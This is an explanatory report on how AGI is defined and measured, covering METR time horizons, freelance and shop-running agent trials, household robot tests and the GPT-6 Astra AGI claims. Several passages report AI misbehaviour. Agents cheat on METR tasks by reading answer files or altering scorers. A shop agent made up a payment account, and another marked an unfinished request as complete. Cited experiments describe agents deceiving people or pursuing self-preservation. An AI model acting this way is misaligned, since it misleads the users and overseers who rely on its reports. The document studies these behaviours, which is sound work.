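Suppose an action has a given result half the time and δ is 0.1. If the agent can handle goals with 11 sub-goals, the estimate of that probability is off by at most about 0.24. The maximum error falls to 0.075 with 101 sub-goals and 0.024 with 1,001. Even if δ is 0.5, the estimate is within 0.1 for an agent that can handle 101 sub-goals. An agent therefore needs accurate knowledge to handle long tasks, even if it is allowed to fail often.

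The proof works by making the agent choose between bets. In a simple example, pressing a button lights a lamp with some unknown probability. An experimenter gives the agent a goal it can reach in two ways. It can tap left first and then have the lamp light at most *k* times in 100 presses, or tap right first and then have it light more than *k* times. A competent agent picks the more likely option. If it taps right when *k* is 29 and left when *k* is 30, the lamp must light about 30% of the time. The experimenter learns this without pressing the button or looking inside the agent.

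The result does not extend to agents that care only about what happens immediately after their next action. Richens and colleagues prove that nobody can recover any of the probabilities from the behaviour of such an agent, even a perfect one.

They also tried the method on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumptions, but the recovered models were still accurate on average and improved as the agents learned to handle longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the theorem to agents that sometimes choose at random and cannot see everything. For random choices, the proof requires δ to be below one half.

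The theorem shows that the agent's behaviour contains the information, but not that the agent uses it to plan. The model may also omit rare events, including accidents that matter a great deal. The theorem also doesn't establish where the knowledge came from. An engineer could have written it in, or the agent could have trained on every goal, so an agent can meet all the assumptions without ever having done an unseen task.

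The theorem also assumes that the environment stays the same, even when the goals are new. Richens and colleagues point out that adapting to changed environments takes strictly more knowledge, including causal knowledge. Unless a system already knows how an unfamiliar environment works, it must learn this before it can meet the theorem's standard for long tasks. This supports the claim that unseen tasks often require a system to gather information.

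### General ability without an agent

The theorem shows that a capable agent must contain a model, but a model can make predictions without pursuing any goal. Some researchers hope to get general ability from such a model, without the dangers of a powerful agent.

Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, described one route in a 2019 report, *Reframing Superintelligence*. He expected "comprehensive AI services", a large collection of systems that each do a bounded job, such as translating a text or checking a design. When a new task comes up, services that specialise in AI development build another service to do it. Each new service is trained for its own task, so none meets the unseen-task condition by itself. The collection as a whole might, if people don't have to specify every task and supervise the development of each service.

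The difficulty is that something has to divide each job among the services and combine the results. If people do it, they are helping with every task. If software does it over several weeks, that software plans, checks results and revises its plans, which makes it an agent. A defender of Drexler can answer that even a coordinating service may have a limited assignment, a budget and an end date, and that such an agent is much less worrying than one with open-ended goals.

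The writer Gwern Branwen argued in 2016 that agents would displace tools anyway, because they don't have to wait for people and they learn faster by choosing what to try. His prediction has mostly held. AI companies built general models instead of thousands of separate services, then turned those models into agents. But developers often divide a job among agents with fixed roles, as DreamTeam's developers did for ARC-AGI-3, so part of Drexler's view still holds.

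*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, proposes another alternative, called Scientist AI, which would explain the world without acting in it. One part would form theories from data, and another would use them to answer questions and estimate the uncertainty of each answer. Researchers could consult it. It could also serve as a guardrail for other people's agents by estimating how likely a proposed action is to cause harm, so that dangerous actions can be stopped.

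A system like this could handle many unseen tasks that only require an answer, but people would have to carry out any experiments a task needed. A user could also turn it into an agent fairly easily, by writing a program that repeatedly queries it for the action that would best achieve a goal and then performs that action. Its safety would therefore depend on who had access to it as well as on its design. A guardrail would have to assess actions unlike any in its data, where its predictions would be least reliable, though a well-calibrated estimate of its uncertainty would help.

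A very capable Scientist AI could count as AGI under Morris and colleagues' definition if it were able to learn new skills, because their definition allows for an AGI that people use only as a consultant. It could not count as AGI under OpenAI's charter, which requires high autonomy.

### The case against full autonomy

Other researchers accept agents but oppose giving up human control of them. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), by Margaret Mitchell and colleagues at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, argues that the risks to people grow as users hand over more control. It defines full autonomy as the ability to write and run code beyond limits that people set in advance. It recommends semi-autonomous systems, which keep some human control, as a better balance of benefits and risks.

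Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025), in *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, define full autonomy differently, as a system developing its own objectives without responsible human oversight. They use a scale from 1990 on which a system may achieve the objectives people set, adapt to changes in its environment, or develop its own objectives. They fear that a fully autonomous system could replace its assigned goal with one disastrous for humanity. They also argue that systems trained on human data pick up human faults such as prejudice and deception, and that some faults may surface only once a system is in use. They reject an expiry date for their position because some of their arguments would hold however good the technology became.

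Oversight also has weaknesses. A supervisor who has approved several hundred harmless actions will probably stop reading them carefully, and a passenger who must take over a car at a second's notice may drive worse than the car would have. Risk also depends on what a system can affect. A fully autonomous agent in a simulation that its developers can reset may be less dangerous than a closely supervised one in a power station. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel therefore call full autonomy undesirable unless people have contained the system's effects, limited its capabilities and made sure its behaviour matches what they want.

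Morris and colleagues cite the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman, who argues that a well-designed system can be highly automated and still give its user a lot of control. For example, a camera can set its own focus and exposure while the photographer chooses the picture.

A few writers defend full autonomy outright. Riesen, for example, made a moral case in 2022 for autonomous weapons that reliably obey the laws of war. Adewumi and colleagues reply that he does not explain how anyone would verify that a weapon does so. Most objections to their position, though, are about how closely people should supervise an agent. Neither these objections nor the requirement that a system handle unseen tasks is a reason to build one that chooses its own objectives. The hotel owner wants a system that can investigate a question she chooses, even if nobody prepared the system for it.

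Capable agents can also depart from the goals people give them. According to *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, experiments have shown that AI agents may deceive people or pursue goals nobody specified, such as self-preservation. Adewumi and colleagues cite 2024 work by Meinke and others, who observed leading models changing their goals. An unseen task may require a system to work out what counts as success, and a system that does this badly can end up pursuing something its user never wanted. The experiments show that agents can depart from their given goals, but not how often they do so in ordinary work.

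## Long work without supervision: time horizons and paid projects

The hotel owner who wanted to know why her German bookings had fallen would gain little from an assistant whose every step she had to check. On a long job, it matters how far a system gets before someone has to correct it. Researchers measure this by giving agents increasingly long tasks to do without help, or by recording how often people step in when agents do real work.

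### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR introduced the best-known measure in March 2025. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, defined a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks a model can do, not how long it can run. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete, so an agent might finish a two-hour task in half an hour.

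The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each is a single job that a manager could not easily split among many workers, such as fixing a program in which each fix exposes another bug. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems would count as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

METR finds a model's horizon in four steps:

1. It pays professionals, who have about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agent. The length of a task is the geometric mean of their successful times, an average that one very slow attempt doesn't distort much.
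2. It runs the agent six times on each task, up to a limit on time and text. Nobody helps the agent during the run.
3. It looks for runs in which the agent may have cheated, and people review them and correct the scores.
4. It fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the length of the task.

The curve has the form

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*)

where *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the 50% horizon and *k* controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The table gives invented results for an agent that attempts ten tasks of each length six times.

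| Time people take | Successful runs out of 60 | Success rate | Rate on the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 56 | 93% | 94% |
| 1 hour | 49 | 82% | 80% |
| 4 hours | 29 | 48% | 50% |
| 16 hours | 12 | 20% | 20% |

The best fit has an *h* of about 4 hours and a *k* of about 1, so this agent has a 50% horizon of about 4 hours and an 80% horizon of about 1 hour.

Cheating can change the result a lot. An agent might find a file containing the expected answers or alter the program that scores its work. Suppose the failures in the table include 6 four-hour runs and 12 sixteen-hour runs in which the agent got full marks by cheating. If METR counted these 18 of the 240 runs as successes, the 50% horizon would double to about 8 hours. The 80% horizon would rise by only about ten minutes, because it depends mostly on shorter tasks.

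Tasks at a model's 50% horizon can have very different success rates. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes on METR's original set of tasks. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so something other than length must have determined which tasks it could do.

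### Rising values and a shortage of long tasks

In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged the test from 170 tasks to 228 and recalculated the time horizons of 14 models. The first three rows below come from that release, which predates a statistical correction METR made in March. The range for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026).

| Model | 50% horizon | Range of uncertainty |
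|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) | About 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (2026) | At least 16 hours | |

In the January figures, the horizon doubled about every seven months over the whole period since 2019, but every 89 days from 2024 onwards.

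The ranges are wide at the top because the test has few tasks that the best models fail. Only 31 of the 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just five of those and estimated the rest. METR now warns that any value above 16 hours is unreliable, and its *Progress Report* (2026) describes even the enlarged test as nearly saturated. Adding longer tasks takes a lot of work, since timing two people on each of 50 tasks that last 32 hours would require 3,200 hours of skilled labor.

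METR released new results on 20 November 2026. The update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that time horizons are doubling every 3.6 months. These two figures are third-hand, but they fit the earlier trend.

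The rate of growth is better established than the horizons themselves. METR's average human times leave out people who tried a task and failed. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for those failures raises the horizons by 28–47%. If the human times were consistently too long or too short by the usual difference between one person and another, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3. But none of the variations in this analysis changed the doubling time by as much as 10%.

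The same proportional increase in time horizon can require different gains in ability. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

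An employer who wants to leave an agent unsupervised will usually care more about the 80% horizon. For Mythos Preview it was about 4 hours, according to Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, no more than a quarter of the 50% figure. Toby Ord proposed a simple explanation for such gaps in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). If an agent has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in each minute of a task, its chance of success halves with every additional *h*:

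chance of success = 0.5^(*t*/*h*)

An agent with a 16-hour horizon would then have an 80% horizon of about 5 hours and a 99% horizon of 14 minutes. METR doesn't report 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short. Ord's model suggests that recovering from mistakes matters a great deal in long work, since an error that the agent notices and repairs doesn't make the task fail.

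### Projects from paid work

METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and results that a program can score, but work for clients is less orderly. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 240 projects that freelancers had already done for pay, including architectural drawings, product designs, animations and video games. Half the projects had taken the freelancer more than about 11.5 hours. Each agent received the client's brief and files and worked without help. People then compared its work with the freelancer's and judged whether a reasonable client would accept it.

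In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, produced acceptable work on 2.5% of the projects, or about six of them. GPT-5 did so on 1.7%. If METR's curve applied to these projects, with GPT-5's horizon of 3.6 hours and a *k* of 1, GPT-5 should have succeeded at about 24% of projects lasting 11.5 hours, so length alone doesn't explain the result. Many projects required visual work, and agents often delivered poor or incomplete files. The scores predate every model released in 2026, so they are a poor guide to what agents can do now.

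*Agents' Last Exam* (2026) covers more occupations, with over a thousand tasks from 55 fields of non-physical work, based on the US government's classification of occupations. More than 250 specialists helped to prepare the tasks. Unlike the freelance projects, every task has an outcome that testers can verify. In June 2026, agents fully passed tasks in the hardest group less than 1% of the time on average. That average covers many combinations of model and harness, so the best combinations may have done better. A full pass is a strict standard, since an agent that does nine-tenths of a job correctly still fails, but it is reasonable if finding the problems in the rest takes a client as long as doing the job.

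### Agents that run a shop

Unlike a freelance project, which ends when the client accepts the work, a business has no natural end. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026) argues that tests that stop at a fixed goal don't show whether an agent can recover from unexpected failures or use past experience to improve.

In Project Vend, a 2025 trial by Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Claude chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers by message, while people from Andon Labs filled the shelves. Claude was good at finding suppliers for unusual requests, but it also sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, let customers talk it into discounts, and told people to send money to an account it had made up. The shop lost money, then did better in a second phase with newer models, better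 tools and fixed procedures such as checking costs before quoting a price. The procedures were task-specific design, so the improvement was not all due to the models.

*MiniCorp* (2026) describes a team of agents that managed an online shop's listings, prices and advertising for at least 12 weeks. Without being instructed to, an agent noticed that shoppers who searched for phrases such as "usb wall charger" were more likely to buy, and rewrote a product's title to match. When asked to pause listings for out-of-stock products, an agent replied with plenty of data and marked the request as complete, but paused nothing. The agents also needed explicit guidance before they would accept short-term losses to help the business grow.

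Failures like the one with the listings are a particular problem for unsupervised work because the task appears finished in the records, and somebody has to look at the shop itself to discover that it isn't.

Tests on real businesses put other people's money at risk. *Business Arena* (2026) therefore simulates a marketplace, using real products, prices and delivery times from the trading site Alibaba.com. Agents have to trade, serve customers, get approvals and pay running costs. A simulation lets researchers repeat the same month many times, but they have to decide in advance what can go wrong.

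### How often people step in

An agent's success rate may include tasks that people helped it complete. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that its researchers had intervened in more than half of the successful agent tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. If agents finish 60 out of 100 jobs but need help with 35 of those 60, their overall success rate is 60%, but only 25% for a manager who wants to leave them unsupervised.

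OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, gives estimates for work that agents in the company completed on their own:

| Work | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that take people 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Tasks that take people 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The rates varied with the kind of work. Agents succeeded without help at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a model's training, but at only 35% of those that involved starting it. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that agents often need close supervision because work that looks finished can contain serious mistakes. If nobody finds a mistake, the work may count as an unaided success.

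Naam argues that such figures discredit METR's chart. After adjusting for vague or impossible requests at OpenAI, he calculates that agents there reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes. For Google, his figure is about 9 minutes. The horizons he gets by extrapolating from METR's results are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively.

Part of this gap comes from how people estimate the length of a task. METR times outsiders who have never seen the project, and Naam notes that an expert in the field might be up to ten times faster. Adjusting for the full tenfold difference would still leave a gap of three or four times. Researchers also choose which jobs to give an agent and may give it harder ones as the models improve, which would hold the success rate down. Naam is right that METR's figures don't predict how long an agent can work unsupervised in a real company, as METR itself says,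 but that doesn't make them wrong as measurements of the tasks METR chose.

How much human help agents need also depends on the kind of thinking a job requires. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished research papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but they made no substantial progress on the questions, and the researchers who had written the papers rejected the results. Two papers are a very small sample, and the researchers might have favoured their own approach. But they knew the problems well, and the agents could not look up the answers because the papers were unpublished.

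METR's November update contains similar evidence. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In these tasks, as in the research papers, the agent has to decide what is worth doing or what counts as good, and no program can check its answer as it works.

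### How familiar the long tasks are

A high time horizon is good evidence that a model can carry out many steps, use tools and recover from some of its mistakes. It is weaker evidence that the model can do tasks it has not seen in training, because most of METR's tasks come from programming and related fields, where laboratories train models on large numbers of purpose-built tasks. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that progress has sped up in recent years mainly on measures of programming and mathematics, two fields that developers have targeted and where software can check the answers. It warns that progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

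Developers could prepare for METR's test without seeing it. The forum post *How to game the METR plot* points out that every task in METR's largest source of tasks has a public description. The original test had only 14 tasks lasting between one and four hours, and most of the six that lasted more than two hours came from cybersecurity contests. A laboratory might therefore raise a model's time horizon considerably by training it on similar contests. The post does not show that any laboratory did this.

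Critics also object that the tasks lack many of the difficulties of ordinary work. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin quotes METR's own list of differences: the agent doesn't have to work with or compete against other agents, few tasks require careful use of scarce resources, and few punish a single mistake. Witkin concludes that the test reveals almost nothing about whether AI will replace workers. This goes too far, since programmers are workers and an agent that can do a day's programming is useful to them. But a model could have a long horizon on these tasks and still be bad at negotiating a contract or running a kitchen.

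A defender of long tasks can answer that real work contains novelty that puzzles lack. No two companies have the same software, customers and past mistakes. In a long job, an agent also creates some of its own problems, because its early decisions determine what it faces later. Nobody could have put those exact situations in the training data. ARC puzzles have unfamiliar rules, but their format is always the same, and the solver never has to deal with the results of its earlier decisions.

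This reply is persuasive for the Remote Labor Index, where clients' briefs differ in many ways that no designer planned. It is less persuasive for a long programming task that consists of familiar steps in a new order, because such a task doesn't require new skills. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, agents succeeded at engineering but failed at research questions, which could reflect this difference. It could also reflect how easy each part is to check, and the study wasn't designed to separate the two explanations.

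### Varying length and novelty separately

Researchers could learn more by varying a task's length and its unfamiliarity independently. Some tests already do part of this. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) varies the length of tasks and records how the causes of failure change. *E-Commerce Bench* describes UltraHorizon, in which agents have to discover the hidden rules of a world they can only partly see, and EdgeBench, in which they learn from one environment for 12 to 72 hours. If an agent fails at a task that is both long and unfamiliar, though, the failure alone doesn't show whether length or unfamiliarity was the problem.

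A fuller test might use programming jobs in two versions. One would be in Python, which models know well, and the other in a language invented for the test, with a manual. People would also be slower in the invented language, so testers would have to time them on both versions and compare tasks that took people equally long. These invented results show what the comparison could reveal:

| | Takes people 1 hour | Takes people 16 hours |
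|---|---|---|
| Python | 90% | 70% |
| Invented language | 60% | 15% |

As tasks get longer, this agent's success rate falls by only 20 points in Python but by 45 points in the invented language. Much of its ability to sustain long tasks would therefore depend on already knowing the work. If the success rate instead fell by about 20 points in both languages, the agent could sustain unfamiliar work nearly as well as familiar work, even if its overall success rate on unfamiliar work was lower.

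The invented language would still resemble real ones, so from a good result testers could conclude only that the agent could learn a new language. They would need similar pairs of tasks in other fields. They would also have to record every correction a person made and invent another language for each round, since developers could train their next model on the previous language.

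## Robots in unfamiliar homes

Tests of long work usually take place on a computer. Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, suggested one that doesn't: a robot should be able to enter a house it has never seen and make a cup of coffee. Most adults could do this, though they might open a few wrong cupboards first. The robot would have to:

- find the kitchen, the coffee, water, a mug and whatever makes coffee in that house;
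- work out how to use it, which could mean a capsule machine, a pot for the stove or a jar of instant coffee;
- open doors, scoop powder and carry a full mug without spilling it;
- notice problems, such as an unplugged machine or yesterday's grounds in the filter.

Developers don't know which kitchen a robot will be tested in, so they can't prepare it for that one, but they can give it a lot of practice at making coffee in others. Chollet therefore used the coffee test as an example of broad generalisation rather than extreme generalisation, which requires new tasks.

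### Whether AGI needs a body

Definitions of AGI differ on whether it must do physical work. Gubrud's definition required machines that could replace people in industry, whereas METR's working definition covers only non-physical jobs. Morris and colleagues say that physical skill would make a system more general but don't require it. When Gary Marcus offered Elon Musk a bet about AGI in 2022, one of his five tests was working as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from Shanghai AI Laboratory, names "physical AGI" as the field's ultimate goal, a term that implies AGI doesn't have to have a body.

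The best argument against requiring AGI to do physical tasks is that a person who becomes paralysed does not lose any general intelligence. A system could also fail such a requirement because of a weak motor. But much human work is physical, and a system that can only explain how to unblock a sink leaves the job to someone else. Both points are sound, though the first is about intelligence and the second is about how much work a system can take over.

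A reasonable compromise would be to give the system a working robot body and see how quickly it learns to use the body. People do something similar when they learn to drive a forklift.

### π0.5 in homes absent from its training

Impressive videos of robots are weak evidence of generality. According to Understanding AI's *Why humanoid robots won’t catch up to human workers any time soon* (2026), people were almost certainly remotely controlling the Tesla Optimus robots that served drinks at a 2024 event. Epoch AI warns that most demonstrations use robots fine-tuned for specific tasks in specific settings.

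The robotics company Physical Intelligence ran a more informative experiment. *π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that controls a wheeled robot with two arms, simple grippers and four cameras. Given an instruction such as "place the dishes in the sink", the model first writes a smaller step, such as "pick up the cup". It then produces movement commands for the arms and wheels, processes new camera images and chooses the next step.

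π0.5 started as a model trained on images and text from the web. Its further training combined several kinds of data:

- about 400 hours of wheeled robots doing household tasks in about 100 homes;
- recordings of fixed robot arms in many other homes, and of various robots in laboratories;
- images from the web with captions, questions and the locations of objects;
- robot recordings that people had labelled with the step in progress;
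- sessions in which people talked a robot through a job one step at a time.

The wheeled robots' household recordings supplied only 2.4% of the examples in the first phase of training. The rest came from other robots and other kinds of data, such as web images.

Black and colleagues tested the model in three real homes and in mock kitchens and bedrooms, none of which were in the training data. They usually ran each task ten times and awarded points for each part.

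| Task | What earned points | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Put four dishes in the sink | Picking up each dish, and placing each in the sink | 8 |
| Put an item in a drawer | Picking it up, opening the drawer, putting it in, closing the drawer | 4 |
| Put clothing in a laundry basket | Picking it up, getting it into or onto the basket, getting it fully inside | 3 |
| Make a bed (mock rooms only) | Straightening the blanket, placing two pillows, and doing both neatly | 5 |

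The score is the percentage of available points, so it can be much higher than the share of finished jobs. A robot that picks up all four dishes but gets only two into the sink earns 75%, even though the job is unfinished. Black and colleagues report that the robots consistently succeeded at a variety of tasks in all three homes, usually taking two to five minutes. However, the robots had trouble with unfamiliar drawer handles and sometimes opened and closed the same drawer repeatedly.

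Black and colleagues tested how the number of training homes affected performance by training versions of the model on wheeled-robot data from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 locations. They gave each version the same number of distinct examples, so that any improvement would come from the variety of locations rather than the amount of data. Average performance in the mock homes generally rose with the number of locations. The version trained on 104 locations did about as well as a comparison model trained on data from the test homes themselves.

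By that point, it made little difference that the homes were new to the robot, but only because the training also included data from other sources. A model trained without that data did significantly worse, even when its training included the test homes. A company that sells such a robot might therefore not need to collect data in each customer's house, at least for chores the robot has already learned.

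### A new place or a new task

Black and colleagues state that all four scored tasks were in π0.5's training data. The evaluation therefore tested whether the robot could do familiar tasks in unfamiliar places, not whether it could do tasks it had never been trained to do.

In another test, they asked the robot to put unfamiliar kinds of objects, such as a funnel or safety goggles, in a drawer. Removing the web data from training made it clearly worse at this, presumably because it had learned from that data what such objects look like. The robot could use that knowledge without having handled the objects, but it already knew how to put things in drawers.

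*RoboDojo* (2026), a benchmark with both simulated and real robots, goes a little further in its category of eight "open" tasks. The instructions for these tasks are absent from training, but the skills they need appear there in other contexts. For example, a robot that has learned to grasp many objects might have to pick up whichever one fits a new description.

In 2026 Physical Intelligence tested a later model on new tasks and on an unfamiliar robot body (Ai, Amin and colleagues, *π0.7*, 2026). The model can take more detailed prompts than π0.5, including generated pictures of how the scene should look after the next step.

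For the new tasks, the robot had to operate kitchen appliances, for example by loading a sweet potato into an air fryer. Physical Intelligence says it collected no demonstrations of these tasks. However, Business Ghana's *Physical Intelligence, a hot robotics startup, says its new robot brain* reports that the researchers searched the training data and found two recordings relevant to air fryers.

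However, a person had to coach the robot aloud through each step, and the stronger reading of "without task-specific training or design" rules out such help during the work. Ai and colleagues could then fine-tune a second model on the coaching to give the instructions, so that the robot worked alone. But that is task-specific training, which even the weaker reading rules out. Teaching a robot this way still takes less effort than guiding its arms through many demonstrations, and it resembles how people learn to use an appliance.

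The model had to fold T-shirts with a pair of industrial arms. It had learned folding from other robots but had no folding data from these arms. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* gives its success rate as 80%. Physical Intelligence says this matched skilled remote operators who were folding shirts with these arms for the first time.

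Ai and colleagues report that success rates were often above 90% on tasks in the training data and between 60% and 80% on unseen tasks. The company was testing its own model, but the gap is evidence that new tasks remained harder even after very varied training.

π0.7 also operated an espresso machine without being fine-tuned for it, about as well as models specialised through reinforcement learning. This comes close to Wozniak's test. But the training data included recordings of earlier specialised models at work, so making espresso was probably not new to it.

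### Language models in charge of a humanoid

π0.5 and π0.7 learned from large collections of robot recordings. On 25 November 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, published a test of whether general-purpose language models can control a robot. AA-Robotics-Sim v0.1 puts them in charge of a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, for ten household and industrial tasks. According to Laurente-Ticong, in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, the robot has three-fingered hands and a camera in its head, and the model controls it by writing and running code.

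Each model gets five practice runs at every task. It keeps only the notes and code it has written, and then attempts the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details. Unfinished attempts can earn some points. GPT-6.2 Astra came first of nine models with 71.0 out of 100, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 with 57.5.

Astra completed 61 of its 100 attempts. Laurente-Ticong reports that all nine models got full marks for walking around packages in a warehouse, and that Astra also excelled at the tasks with a toy piano, an abacus and a conveyor belt. If Astra completed all 40 attempts at these four tasks, it completed only 21 of the 60 attempts at the other six.

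None of the nine models got any laundry into the washing machine. In 90 attempts to load a dishwasher, they put a total of five dishes in the rack. In a separate experiment, the researchers told the models that a dish was fragile, and seven of the nine, including Astra, broke it at least once.

Within a few months, OpenAI raised its score by about 25 points, to 46.1 with GPT-6 Astra, and Anthropic raised its score by about 28 points, to 29.1 with Claude Fable 5.1, so the failures with laundry may not last long.

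#### What the practice and the balance controller supplied

The practice runs let the models learn how the robot responded and which methods worked. A model could, for example, write notes on how to approach the conveyor belt and reuse them in the scored attempts. No person wrote these notes, and the model's weights didn't change, so this was neither task-specific training in the usual sense nor human design. But people chose the task in advance and provided a safe place to practise. By the time scoring began, only the scene was new, so the first practice run would better measure how a model handles an unseen task.

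A separate controller kept the robot balanced, so the models did not have to learn to stand or walk. Their full marks for warehouse navigation are therefore evidence that they could choose a route and steer, but not that they could control legs. The controller was not specific to any of the ten tasks, and its help resembles the reflexes that keep a person upright while she thinks about something else.

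### Reasoning, hands and control software

The evidence suggests that robots fail at short household jobs more because they can't carry out the right action, or because the software connecting the model to the robot interferes, than because they choose the wrong action.

In one comparison, Black and colleagues had an expert choose the steps instead of π0.5. The robot did no better, so its remaining failures on those tasks probably came mostly from carrying out the steps. Choosing the steps still took some training, since the robot did worst when GPT-4 chose them. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the roboticist Benjie Holson likewise says that putting the steps of making tea in order is the easy part.

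On RoboDojo, too, the models with the most knowledge were not always the most dexterous. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* reports that GPT-6 Astra was briefly the top model on the benchmark's simulated tasks. It did very well at arranging number tiles to make the largest possible number, but struggled with precise movements such as putting tubes into a rack. The best specialised robot models had the opposite strengths. Astra's first place therefore depended partly on how many tasks of each kind the designers included.

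The simulated humanoid had similar trouble with its hands. In every successful attempt to put a box on a shelf, the model pressed the box between the robot's palms without closing the fingers. This was a sensible way around a weak grip, but it doesn't work for a wet plate or a sock. Having a person control the same simulated robot could help explain the laundry failures. If she also failed, the hands or the simulation might be at fault instead of the models.

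The control software can matter as much as the model. Y Combinator's *Robocurve* describes Robocurve as a company that builds independent tests of real robots. Laurente-Ticong reports that Robocurve had Astra use physical robot arms to stand three bottles upright. Robocurve then added tools that let the model adjust the arms' speed and send several commands in one response. The model and the limit on how many times the software could call it stayed the same.

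| | Original controls | Modified controls |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts | 5 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Median time | 16.6 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Average AI cost per attempt | $164.34 | $12.72 |

Ten attempts with each version is a small sample. If the two versions were equally good, a difference in successes this large would occur about 3% of the time. But the savings in time and cost are also large, which makes it hard to blame the original failures entirely on Astra's reasoning or the arms.

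*Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar dependence in language models controlling several real and simulated robots. The models mostly failed when they had to command the joints directly, but did better when they supervised a controller that had already learned to move the robot.

Whether such software counts as outside help depends on what it contains, as with the harnesses in ARC-AGI-3. Tools for changing an arm's speed or queuing commands are useful for many jobs, so they are more like part of the robot's body than a solution to one task. If engineers instead wrote a "load the washing machine" command, they would be doing much of the task themselves.

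Models may also be able to write some of this software. The Decoder's *AI models fail at robot control without human-designed building blocks* describes CaP-Agent0, a system in which AI agents write robot programs from basic commands. It matched or beat programs written by people on four of seven tasks. Testers could finalize the control software before choosing the tasks, so that people can't tailor it to a particular job, and let the model write any additions it can.

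## The claim that GPT-6 Astra is AGI

In September 2026, the president of OpenAI and the head of Nvidia each suggested that AGI had arrived, or was arriving, with GPT-6 Astra, the model that had nearly mastered the ARC-AGI-3 games. Neither defined AGI or gave a test for it. Astra meets some definitions of AGI and falls well short of others, so whether they were right depends mostly on the definition.

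### What Brockman and Huang claimed

At the launch on 3 September, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, predicted that people would one day date the creation of AGI to "about this time" and perhaps to Astra itself, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. He also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". When asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI, he replied that no contract still depended on the term, as OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft once had, and that AGI was a "mission concept or spiritual concept". The technology writer Siegler quotes this exchange from a report in The New Stack.

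Brockman was just as vague in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch. He thought the previous model, Astra or the next one might be the one to cross most people's threshold for AGI. Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada* (2026) cites an Axios report that Brockman personally believed AGI had arrived but left users to decide whether Astra qualified.

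Three days later, Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, wrote on X, without these qualifications, that AGI had arrived. According to Fortune (2026), he first posted that OpenAI had trained Astra on 300,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, then deleted the post and gave the number as 100,000. The number of chips indicates how much computing went into Astra but not what it can do.

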